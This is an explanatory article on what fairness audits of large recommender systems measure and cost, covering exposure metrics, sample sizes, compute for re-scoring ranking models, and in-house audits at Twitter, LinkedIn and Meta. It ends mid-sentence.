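# The Cost of Auditing Very Large Recommender Systems for Fairness, and Who Can Afford It

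## What a fairness audit of a recommender system measures, and who carries it out

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as social media posts, videos, songs, products or job advertisements. The largest serve hundreds of millions of people a day. Nobody can look through everything on offer, so the order strongly influences which creators find an audience and which job seekers hear of a vacancy.

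A fairness audit is a systematic test of whether a system's results differ between groups of people in a way that is unfair by a stated standard. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey of search engines and recommenders, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) use "bias" for a measurable deviation from some target and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgement about it. Measurement alone can establish bias, but finding a system unfair also requires someone to choose a rule. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications for *Fairness in Recommender Systems* and found that most did not make clear which value judgement they rested on, or whose it was.

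### From billions of items to one screen

Instagram's Explore page, where users go to find something new, is a convenient example because its owner, Meta, has documented it. Some of the selection happens before anyone opens the page. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes moderation as the first stage of recommenders in general, in which software blocks posts that break the platform's rules and marks others for demotion later.

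When a user opens Instagram's Explore page, the system gathers candidate posts by several methods, for instance by picking trending posts or posts similar to those the user has liked. A common technique trains two neural networks, one that turns users into lists of numbers and one that does the same for posts. Training brings a user's numbers close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with, so the system can find candidates by looking for posts with numbers close to the user's. According to Meta's public page *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the candidate-gathering stage yields up to 1,500 items out of the billions available. A light model then cuts them to 100, and a heavier model scores those.

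The heavier model estimates the probability that this user will click on the post, like it, ask to see fewer posts like it, and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products for welcome actions such as clicks and likes, and subtracts the product for a request to see fewer such posts (Meta, 2023).

The system ranks items by a relevance score, its estimate of how likely a user is to engage with each item. Meta's staff tune the weights behind this score. Raising the weight on likes moves up the kind of post that people tend to like, along with the creators of those posts.

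The last steps are filtering and mixing. The system removes or demotes posts that other models have flagged as harmful, and it may spread out posts by the same author. Many feeds also mix in advertisements and other material from separate systems. On X, a component called Home Mixer assembles the feed, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which based its report on the company's published code. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found that about one video in four was an advertisement.

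An unfair difference can arise at any of these stages. If candidate gathering leaves out one group's posts, the ranking model never scores them, and ranking the remaining 100 fairly will not correct the omission. Someone who sees only the finished screen cannot tell at which stage the posts were lost. A platform may also have several recommender systems, so an auditor has to choose one to test. Meßmer and Degeling point out that YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay and short videos are separate products with their own teams and objectives, and engineers at Meta write that Instagram also ranks comments, notifications and the people a user might tag.

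### Fairness to users, fairness to providers

User-side fairness concerns whether different groups of users get recommendations of equal quality or equal access to opportunities. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites research on films and music in which women and older users got less accurate recommendations. As an example of unequal access, Ekstrand and colleagues describe a property site that could predict everyone's clicks equally well and still steer minority buyers towards a few neighbourhoods, which US housing law forbids. Clicks can hide the problem because people click on what they see, so a user who would have preferred somebody else's list has no way to show it.

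Provider-side fairness concerns whether different groups of creators, sellers or advertisers get a fair share of attention. Researchers call this attention "exposure" and usually estimate it from how often an item appears and how high it ranks. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a common rule of thumb that weights each rank by 1/log(1 + rank). With base-2 logarithms, first place has a weight of 1, third place a half and seventh place a third.

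### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows ten posts in order of relevance score, five from creators in group A and five from creators in group B.

| Rank | Group | Position weight | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| 2 | B | 0.631 | 0.80 |
| 3 | A | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| 4 | A | 0.431 | 0.60 |
| 5 | B | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| 6 | A | 0.356 | 0.40 |
| 7 | B | 0.333 | 0.30 |
| 8 | A | 0.315 | 0.20 |
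| 9 | B | 0.301 | 0.10 |
| 10 | B | 0.289 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 4.54, of which group B's posts hold 1.94. Group B's exposure share is therefore 42.7 percent.

One standard compares a group's share of exposure with its share of items. Group B made half the posts, but its share of exposure is 7.3 percentage points lower than that, so an auditor who applies this standard will find the feed unfair to B. Another standard compares exposure with relevance. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), the report on a shared exercise for search researchers, subtracts a group's share of relevance from its share of exposure. Group B's relevance scores add up to 1.75 out of 4.55, or 38.5 percent. Its share of exposure is 4.3 points higher, so any unfairness is to group A. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) expresses both standards as ratios. By these ratios, group B gets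 25 percent less exposure than A per post, and 19 percent more per unit of relevance.

The two standards sometimes agree. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The women are half the applicants and hold 49 percent of the total relevance, but ranking by score gives them less than 36 percent of the exposure. This ranking fails both standards, and it turns a very small difference in score into a large difference in attention.

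When the standards conflict, the dispute is mostly about whether to trust the relevance scores. There are good reasons to consider relevance. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a pianist on a job site used mainly by carpenters and electricians, and showing that profile to every recruiter would help no one. But the scores come from past behaviour, including prejudiced behaviour. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small lead could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women. In the ten-post example, if group B's posts were worth 20 percent more to users than the system estimates, B's share of relevance would exceed its share of exposure, and the verdict under the second standard would reverse. The position weights matter just as much. If users never scroll past the fifth post, B's exposure share drops to 34.5 percent, and B gets too little exposure under both standards.

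An outsider who can record the feed and identify each creator's group can make the first comparison. The second comparison requires relevance scores, and a good estimate of exposure requires records of how far people scroll, both of which the platform holds. Even with this data, the choice of measure is unsettled. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examined measures in current use and found that some cannot produce a number in certain cases, for example because they divide by zero.

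### Why a loan model is easier to audit

Most methods for testing algorithmic fairness were developed for yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan. An auditor with access to a loan model can submit the same application twice, change only the applicant's sex, and compare the answers. The bank also eventually learns who repaid. Ekstrand and colleagues explain why little of this applies to recommender systems. Only one item can hold first place, so raising one item lowers another. The same item is ranked many times, so an auditor has to average over many lists instead of relying on one. Recommendations also have no outcome like repayment to check against, because whether a song was a good recommendation depends on the listener.

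Recommendations also vary so much from one account to another that small differences between groups are hard to detect. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of test accounts on TikTok. An auditor runs a test account, often automatically, to record what the system shows it. When two accounts behaved identically, the hashtags on the videos they saw overlapped by only about 10 percent on average. An audit that compares "male" and "female" accounts has to distinguish any gap between them from this variation.

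Recommender systems also change after an audit, and Meta can retrain its Explore models every hour. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2021 that TikTok drew the newspaper's automated accounts into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect. Mosnar and colleagues also got a different result from earlier academic studies, which had found that following a creator shaped the TikTok feed most. In their early 2025 tests, watching time had the most influence. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since TikTok's own records for most of the test accounts included none of the likes and follows they had made through the website.

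A recommender system's recommendations affect the data it is later trained on. Posts that few people see collect few likes, and a model that learns from likes may then score them lower. Ekstrand and colleagues describe how a system tuned for average satisfaction can serve a minority of users so badly that they leave, which raises the average. An auditor who then surveys the remaining users will find them satisfied and miss those who left.

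### Who audits, and what they can see

| Auditor | What they can see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Logs, relevance scores, code, experiments on live users | The company decides what to publish |
| Paid audit firms | Records, staff and systems that the platform opens to them | The company under audit pays the bill |
| Regulators | Data and explanations that they can demand by law | Their powers end at the border |
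| Universities | Test accounts, users' own data, research APIs, sometimes internal data | They rarely see relevance scores |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Test accounts, users' own data, complaints, leaks | They have little claim on internal data |

Writers on auditing sort auditors into first, second and third parties, but disagree about how to define them. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, defines second parties as contractors, such as the big four accountancy firms, and third parties as those with no contract with the company. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that some people would also call a hired consultant a third party, and that the work of academics, journalists and non-profits is not conventionally counted as auditing, although it has exposed serious faults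 in AI systems. The distinction matters in the EU because the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, requires external audits of every very large online platform, meaning one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and contractors conduct these audits. Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses a lenient audit to legitimise what it was already doing.

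How much an auditor can see matters more than the label. *Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from grey-box and white-box access, where the auditor can also see some or all of the system's workings. It adds "outside-the-box" access to documents and internal evaluations. Most outside work on recommenders is black-box, and each method has limits. Test accounts allow controlled comparisons, but they do not behave like people, and they mostly run in a web browser while most users are on phones. Data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of their own platform data, captures real behaviour but rules out controlled experiments. A research API, which lets approved researchers query some of a platform's data through software, shows what people posted but little about how the system ranked it.

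Platforms can see far more of their own recommender systems than outsiders can. AlgorithmWatch concludes that they often carry out the best audits for this reason, but that few of them have the credibility to make outsiders believe the results. Even a platform can't directly check whether it treats users equally across race or disability if it never asks them about either.

### Four costs

Every audit requires some mix of data, computing, staff time and legal risk. The data include records of who saw what and the group that each user or creator belongs to. A platform collects most of the viewing records in normal operation, while an outsider has to build them one screen or one volunteer at a time. Computing is needed to store the records and, in more ambitious audits, to rerun the ranking models under different conditions. The amount needed can be trivial or very large, depending on the question.

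Staff time is easy to underestimate. Mosnar and colleagues spent roughly nine person-months over five months, even though they were repeating studies that others had designed. Published code was incomplete or missing, and TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times while they worked. Audits also require varied skills. Meßmer and Degeling want an audit to involve specialists in the risk under study, people who know how to collect and evaluate platform data, representatives of the groups affected, and lawyers where the law is at issue.

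Both outside auditors and platforms that audit themselves face legal risk. Outsiders who run automated accounts may breach a platform's terms of use, and those who handle users' data take on duties under privacy law. Even the mildest sanction, a ban, can disrupt an audit. TikTok banned 20 of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during or after the study, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the test. A platform that audits itself does not face this obstacle, but if it finds a gap between men and women in who sees job advertisements, a court may later ask for its record of the finding.

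## How much data and computing an audit needs

The amount of data an audit needs depends mainly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. The amount of computing depends on whether the auditor only counts what the system showed or also reruns its ranking model. An auditor can estimate both before collecting any data.

### Detecting a gap between two groups

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system shows a job advertisement to women as often as to men. The auditor records what each group sees and compares the share of items that were the advertisement. These shares will differ a little by chance even if the system treats both groups alike, so the sample has to be large enough for a real gap to stand out. The standard formula for the number of observations in each group is:

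n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the true rates in the two groups. The value of z_a sets the false alarm rate. It is 1.96 at the usual 5 percent significance level, where an audit of a system with no gap will wrongly report a gap one time in 20. The value of z_b sets how often the audit misses a real gap. It is 0.84 at 80 percent power, where the audit will detect a gap of the assumed size four times out of five.

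If the true rates are 1.0 and 1.1 percent, the auditor needs about 163,000 observations per group. If they are 10 and 15 percent, 683 are enough. Most of the difference arises because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. Rare outcomes also require more data. Rates of 50 and 55 percent differ by the same proportion as 1.0 and 1.1 percent, but the auditor can tell them apart with about 1,600 observations per group.

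A platform can easily collect even the larger number. If 200 million people each see 200 posts a day, it logs 326,000 observations, enough for both groups, in less than a second.

*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) gives a more cautious formula for a different kind of audit. The auditor recruits people whose group and job qualifications are known, and the platform returns the relevance scores it would give them for a job advertisement. The fairness gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of qualified people who receive a particular score. Each group must contain at least (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ) qualified people, where α is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, |A| is the number of groups, |Y| is the number of possible scores and δ is the chance of error the auditor will accept.

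With a tolerated gap of 0.2, two groups, 100 possible scores and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives 450 qualified people per group. The auditor needs about four times as many if the platform adds noise to protect their privacy. If only half of the people recruited are qualified, the auditor has to recruit twice the number needed.

The formula holds whatever the true rates are, so it requires more people than necessary when an outcome is rare. For a yes-or-no outcome and a gap of 0.1 percentage points, it requires about 10 million people per group, roughly 60 times as many as the standard formula. An auditor who knows roughly how common an outcome is can therefore plan a much smaller study.

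### Repeated observations of one account

The standard sample-size formula assumes that observations are independent, but two hundred posts from one person's feed are not, because the system chose them all for the same person. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per account and r is the correlation between two observations of the same account. If r is 0, every post adds new information, and if r is 1, only the first post from each account does.

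With 200 items per account and r = 0.05, the multiplier is 10.95. The small gap, 1.0 against 1.1 percent, now requires about 1.8 million observations from 8,900 accounts per group. The large gap, 10 against 15 percent, requires 38 accounts per group.

Watching each account for longer soon helps very little. Detecting the small gap takes about 15,900 accounts per group with 20 items per account, and 8,200 with 2,000 items. More items per account cannot reduce the number below about 8,150, which is the original 163,000 multiplied by r. An auditor near that limit can only improve the audit by adding accounts, which platforms ban and volunteers are slow to supply.

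The number of accounts needed depends heavily on r, which an auditor rarely knows in advance. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the small gap requires 33,300 accounts per group and the large gap requires 140. An auditor can estimate r with a small pilot study.

### More groups, and groups that the auditor has to guess

A system may treat women and men alike on average, and older and younger people alike, and still treat older women badly. To check for this, an auditor has to divide people by several characteristics at once. Five age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups make 40 intersecting groups. Each group needs as many accounts as before, so the total rises from 17,900 to about 357,000 for the small gap and from 76 to about 1,500 for the large gap.

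Forty groups also form 780 pairs. If the auditor tests every pair at 5 percent significance, about 39 will appear to show a gap even if the system has none. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 780, which roughly triples the sample needed. Detecting the small gap then requires more than a million accounts in total, and detecting the large gap requires about 4,500.

These totals assume the auditor can recruit the same number of people from every group. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes the number of samples in the smallest group as the natural measure of how much data an audit needs, since extra samples from one group can't make up for a shortage in another. If the smallest of the 40 groups makes up 0.5 percent of users and the auditor recruits at random, the auditor must recruit about 1.8 million people to find 8,900 members of that group.

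Auditors often have to guess people's groups from names, photographs or postcodes. Suppose two equally large groups have true rates p1 and p2, and the auditor mistakenly assigns a share e of each group to the other. The people labelled as group 1 then have an average rate of (1 − e)p1 + e·p2, and those labelled as group 2 have e·p1 + (1 − e)p2. The difference is (1 − 2e)(p1 − p2). The measured gap is therefore 1 − 2e times the real one, and the sample has to be 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large to detect it.

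| Wrong guesses | Share of the gap that remains | Data needed | Accounts per group, small gap | Accounts per group, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | × 1 | 8,900 | 38 |
| 10% | 80% | × 1.6 | 14,000 | 59 |
| 20% | 60% | × 2.8 | 24,800 | 104 |
| 30% | 40% | × 6.3 | 55,800 | 234 |
| 40% | 20% | × 25 | 223,200 | 935 |

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) found this problem in audits that run pairs of advertisements and compare who receives them. Auditors who ignored the errors in their guesses missed real differences, and adjusting for the expected error made the test more sensitive. In the simpler comparison above, an auditor who knows e can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2e to recover its true size. But this widens the margin of error by the same factor, so it does not reduce the data needed.

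The calculation also assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to what people see. If an auditor guesses sex from viewing habits, women who watch a lot of football may be counted as men, and the measured gap may be larger than the real one. Guessing is even harder for intersecting groups. If the auditor guesses three characteristics separately and each guess is right 90 percent of the time, all three are right for only 73 percent of people.

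A careful outsider can therefore find a large gap between two known groups with fewer than a hundred accounts. Finding small gaps between intersecting groups takes more accounts than anyone but the platform is likely to have, so an outside audit that finds no gaps has usually ruled out only large ones.

### Whether better queries can replace more data

An auditor who can choose which inputs to submit to a model may need fewer observations than one who takes them as they come. Yan and Zhang (2022) began the theory of such audits in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They studied demographic parity, which requires a model's average output to be the same for every group, and derived upper and lower limits on the number of queries that the best possible method needs. They also set out a stricter goal, an audit that protects against a company altering its model afterwards.

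*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extended the theory to any number of groups. It measures unfairness as the largest difference in average output between any two groups. Existing methods either build a copy of the model from its answers and audit the copy, which also gives the auditor the means to steal the model, or estimate each group's average directly, which needs large samples. Ajarra and Basu's method learns only a function that compares members of different groups.

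The method needs at most on the order of (d + log(4/δ))/ε queries, where ε is the permitted error, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and d measures how complex the possible comparisons between groups are. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of queries, whereas it would quadruple the size of a random sample. Ajarra and Basu also considered a dishonest company that falsifies some of its answers to hide a gap. If the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half, a modified version of the method still works but needs more queries.

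Recommender systems probably can't benefit much from this. The theory assumes that the auditor can query the model directly and knows a family of models that includes it. Most outsiders have neither that access nor that knowledge, and d is probably very large for a ranking model with billions of parameters.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals could replace data. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with known fairness gaps, then trained neural networks of various sizes to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internal layers by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between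 two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

The result was different when the task was to detect whether a developer had secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many answers they saw, and access to the internal layers helped most. The classifiers had five input features and did not rank items, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a recommender system, but the reasoning about averages probably will, at least for an auditor who can trust the answers.

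### The cost of re-scoring

Some audits require running the platform's ranking model again, for example to find out how the scores would change if the model treated every user as a man. The auditor needs access to the model for this, and the amount of computing is the number of scores multiplied by the number of operations (additions and multiplications) per score.

On X, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the main feed, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who examined the company's published code. Re-scoring one set for each of a million users requires 1.7 billion scores. If each score takes a billion operations and a graphics processor (GPU) performs 10^14 useful operations a second, this takes about 5 hours on one GPU.

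An auditor who suspects that one group's posts never reach the ranking model has to look beyond the 1,700 candidates. Scoring a whole catalogue of 100 million items for the same million users takes about 280,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on a thousand GPUs.

Industrial models published in 2025 and 2026 mostly need more than a billion operations to score one item. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance ranking model with 1.1 billion parameters that replaced one with 16 million on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The computation needed to score 512 items rose from 107 billion operations to 2.1 trillion, or from 0.2 billion to 4.1 billion per item. The largest version of its successor tested for online shopping has 7.6 billion parameters and needs about 24 billion operations per item (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *TokenMixer-Large*).

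*HeMix* (2026) describes a smaller industrial model that needs 1.9 billion operations per candidate. MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard speed tests for AI hardware, uses a recommender called DLRMv3 that needs about 260 billion. The recommenders in earlier versions of the test needed 5 million and 40 million.

The table applies these figures to the same two jobs. It prices each GPU at $10,000 per year, or $1.14 an hour, a rough estimate from *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) that mostly reflects the purchase price. An auditor who rents GPUs is likely to pay more.

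| Model | Operations per score | Hours on one GPU, 1,700 candidates per user | Cost | Cost, whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin's earlier model | 0.2 billion | 1 | $1 | $66,000 |
| HeMix | 1.9 billion | 9 | $10 | $600,000 |
| RankMixer | 4.1 billion | 19 | $22 | $1.3 million |
| TokenMixer-Large | 24 billion | 113 | $130 | $7.6 million |
| DLRMv3 | 260 billion | 1,230 | $1,400 | $82 million |

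These figures are rough. Both ByteDance teams say their counts are for training, and scoring alone takes less computation. By a formula in the RankMixer paper, scoring takes two operations per parameter, or 2.2 billion operations for the larger model. Researchers also seem to count differently. *HeMix* gives about 16 billion operations for a RankMixer model with 850 million parameters, which is four times ByteDance's figure for a larger one.

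The amount of computing also depends on the system's design. *SequenceO1* (2026) compares two ways of taking account of a user's last 100,000 actions. One needs 43 billion operations per candidate. The other needs only 0.67 billion, because it does most of the computation on the user's history once and reuses the result for many candidates.

The assumed speed of 10^14 operations a second is about a third of what a common data-centre GPU can do in theory. ByteDance's RankMixer reaches 45 percent of the theoretical maximum and the advertising version of its TokenMixer-Large reaches 60 percent, but the model that RankMixer replaced reached only 4.5 percent. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43 percent when training a small RankMixer model on a public video dataset. That model needed 59 million operations per item, so even at that rate it would process 1.7 billion items in about 6 hours.

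Scoring the candidates therefore costs little in every case, and far less than the nine person-months of work that Mosnar and colleagues spent on their TikTok audit. An auditor can also use far fewer than a million users. Detecting the small gap from the earlier examples requires 17,900 accounts, and RankMixer could re-score their candidates in about 20 minutes.

### Memory, features and retraining

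The count of operations leaves out several things that can cost more than the scoring, including memory. A ranking model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, video or other item it covers. The main embedding table in DLRMv3 has a billion rows of 512 numbers, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes per number. The GPUs in the *EvoSkillRec* experiments have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an auditor would need 13 of them to hold the table, or would have to keep it in slower memory. The earlier versions of the test needed about 50 gigabytes.

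Moving numbers between memory and processor also takes time. Jiang and colleagues found that when their model served live users, its main operation spent more time fetching data from memory than calculating, because live requests arrive in small batches. An audit has no users waiting for results, so it can score in large batches and avoid much of this delay.

The auditor also needs the model's inputs. TokenMixer-Large uses more than 500 features, including item statistics, IDs and the user's past behaviour. To reproduce a score from last month, the auditor needs the values at that moment, such as how many likes a video had then. Storing 500 features for 1.7 billion pairs of users and posts takes 3.4 terabytes at four bytes per feature, and a long viewing history takes far more than four bytes. If the platform did not save these values at the time, engineers have to reconstruct them from logs,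 which can take much longer than computing the scores on GPUs.

Retraining is the most expensive of these steps. An auditor who wants to know whether the use of location data causes a gap has to train one version of the model with it and another without. Jiang and colleagues report that scaling up their live-streaming model to about 2 billion parameters took 60 days of data, at 17 billion records a day. That is about a trillion records, 600 times as many as in the re-scoring job. At RankMixer's cost per record, one training run comes to about $13,000. The auditor needs at least two runs, and preferably several of each version, because runs of the same version can differ by chance. A university could afford this, but only the company has the records.

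### Ranking against a sample of items

To save computing, researchers often score only a small part of a catalogue. They take an item that a user is known to have liked, add perhaps a hundred random items, and check how high the recommender ranks the liked item among them. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that this shortcut can give the wrong answer about which of two recommenders is better, however many times the test is repeated.

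Krichene and Rendle's example has a catalogue of 10,000 items and five test cases. Recommender A puts the liked item in 100th place every time. Recommender C puts it in 2nd place once and between 212th and 5,342nd place in the other four cases. A user who looks at the top ten would find the item once in five cases with C and never with A. They then ranked each liked item against only 99 random ones. An item in 100th place ranks above about 99 percent of the catalogue, so on average only one of the 99 random items ranks above it. In this test, A placed the liked item in the top ten every time, and C did so 57 percent of the time.

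The order of the recommenders can also depend on sample size. By average precision, which gives most weight to the first few places, A came out best with 200 sampled items and C with 500. When Krichene and Rendle tested real recommenders on film ratings, measures that emphasise the top of the list would have ranked the worst one first.

A fairness audit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the results for A and C came from one recommender serving two groups of users. On the full catalogue, the group with A's results gets worse recommendations, because its members never find what they like in the top ten. On the sample, the other group appears to get worse recommendations, so a company acting on the audit would help the wrong people.

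Provider-side audits face a similar problem. An item in 100th place has a weight of 0.15 under the position weights used earlier to estimate exposure. In the sampled test, the same item's weight averaged 0.72, so a creator whom hardly anyone sees would appear to get plenty of attention.

The simplest correction for sampling scales the sampled rank up to the size of the catalogue, so that 2nd place among 100 items becomes 102nd place among 10,000. But 1st place among 100 stays 1st place, whether the item really ranks 1st or 50th, and these top positions matter most for exposure. Krichene and Rendle found that corrected measures identify the better recommender more often but vary more from one sample to the next. They advise avoiding sampling where possible.

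Choosing the sampled items more carefully helps only partly. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, found that sampling popular items gives a harder and more realistic test than sampling at random, but still does not give an item's true rank. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) argues for a return to ranking every item. *REPREC* (2026) still tests its recommender on 200 sampled items per user, some chosen at random and some by popularity.

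An auditor on a limited budget is better off sampling users and ranking every item for each one. Sampling users at random makes the result less precise, by an amount the formulas above predict, but it does not favour one group over another. With a model as costly to run as RankMixer, ranking 100 million items once for each of the 76 accounts needed for the large gap takes 87 hours on one GPU and costs about $100. Doing the same for the 17,900 accounts needed for the small gap costs about $23,000.

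## Audits that platforms run on their own systems

A platform's staff already have the logs, models and computing power that an outside auditor has to obtain. They can also run live experiments, in which a random group of users gets a different version of the system from everyone else. Twitter, LinkedIn and Meta have each publicly described some of their in-house fairness work.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

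When Twitter, now X, began to personalise its main feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. It tracked a random 4 percent with the personalised feed for comparison. Huszár, Belli and colleagues used this experiment in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to test whether personalisation gave some politicians more attention than others. About 9.3 million people in the experiment used Twitter each day in 2020, nearly 2 million of them on the old feed. The old-feed group alone was some 200 times the 8,900 accounts per group needed to detect the small gap in the earlier examples.

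The study is a provider-side audit, but it compares posts' exposure with what the same posts get without personalisation, not with their number or relevance. For each party, the researchers counted how many people in each group saw at least one post by its politicians. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. An amplification of 0 percent means the party reached the same share of people on both feeds, and 100 percent means personalisation doubled its reach.

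The data covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In Canada, personalisation raised the Liberals' reach by 43 percent and the Conservatives' by 167 percent. In the UK, the figures were 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

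When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people on the old feed and 200 on the new one. If their audiences were identical on the old feed and don't overlap on the new one, their party's reach rises from 100 to 400. If their audiences didn't overlap on the old feed and are identical on the new one, their party's reach stays at 200. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to compare parties or politicians, and can't make that decision from the data.

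The researchers also examined about 100 million posts that linked to US news articles. Personalisation slightly favoured right-leaning sources, but the pattern depended on which of two organisations' ratings of media bias they used.

Even Twitter lacked the data to study some countries. For each country, the study required at least 100,000 accounts on the old feed and a reliable list of legislators' accounts. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had too few users, and India, Brazil and Mexico had no reliable list. Since the experiment was already running, most of the extra cost was probably staff time, including time spent matching Canadian legislators to their accounts by hand.

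### Why the study could not identify the cause

The experiment compared two complete feeds that differed in several ways. The personalised feed ranked posts by the user's predicted likes, replies and reposts, added posts from accounts the user did not follow, and applied some hand-written rules. Any of these differences, or the behaviour of politicians and users, could have produced the gap between parties. If Conservative politicians wrote posts that drew more replies, a model that ranks posts partly by predicted replies would promote them even without information about party. Huszár and colleagues mention differences in party strategy as a possible explanation.

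In a statement published with the study, Twitter wrote that it had identified what was happening but not why. It considered the gap in amplification a problem only if it came from how the company had built the algorithm rather than how people interacted with it. These causes are hard to separate, because deciding to reward interactions such as replies is part of building the algorithm.

The two groups also influenced each other. People on the old feed saw posts that people on the personalised feed had reposted, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the real ones. Twitter had also changed its ranking over the years, partly in response to this experiment. Imana and colleagues, in their paper on audits with platform support, cite the study as an example of how confounding factors prevent researchers from identifying the source of a bias. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction,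 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, experiments that isolate the effect of a ranking algorithm seldom examine which part of the algorithm causes it.

A platform could investigate further by changing one element at a time, for example by lowering the weight on replies for a new random group and checking whether the gap between parties shrinks. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, and they could not fully check the original one. Twitter offered researchers aggregated data on request, which would let them repeat the main calculations but not verify the underlying counts. It said sharing the raw data would be extremely difficult without compromising users' privacy.

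### Routine checks at LinkedIn

Twitter's study was a single investigation, whereas LinkedIn built software that can test a model for fairness every time engineers retrain it. *LiFT* (Vasudevan, 2020) describes this software, the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, which runs on Apache Spark, an open-source system that divides a calculation among many computers.

The toolkit first reduces the data to what the test requires: an ID for each record, the model's prediction and the correct answer. It uses the IDs to match these records to a separate dataset of protected characteristics such as sex. Each computer then counts the right and wrong predictions for each group in its share of the records. Adding up these counts gives a table small enough for one computer to calculate the fairness measures.

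To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the toolkit shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. Running these shuffles across many computers was slow, so the toolkit runs them on a single computer with a random sample of the data. Vasudevan found that about 100,000 records were enough. A sample of that size can detect most gaps, but if it is split evenly between two groups with rates of 1.0 and 1.1 percent, the standard formula predicts that it would detect the difference only about one time in three.

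LinkedIn tried the toolkit on three of its models, with datasets of 3.5 million to 28 million records. Calculating the fairness measures took roughly a tenth of the computing needed to score the test data, and matching the two datasets took about half of the calculation time.

Interpreting the results was harder. One model, which helps keep members safe, seemed biased against people of unknown sex in one country because LinkedIn knew the sex of very few members there.

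A second safety model caught a larger share of its target cases in one sex than in the other. This followed mathematically from the team's other requirements. Suppose a model detects fake accounts, and in both groups 90 percent of the accounts it flags are fake and it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of genuine ones. It then catches 86 percent of the fake accounts in a group where 5 percent of accounts are fake, but 41 percent in a group where 10 percent are. LinkedIn accepted the difference because human reviewers handled the cases the model missed.

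The third model, which ranked jobs, placed relevant results above irrelevant ones about equally well across sexes and countries. This is evidence of equal accuracy, but not evidence that women and men see equally well-paid jobs. Vasudevan acknowledges many other ways to define a fair ranking.

### Meta's settlement and the Variance Reduction System

Legal pressure led Meta to change how it delivers ads, after outside studies found that its system showed some ads unevenly by race and sex. The US Justice Department sued the company on June 21, 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's web page about the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction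 System.

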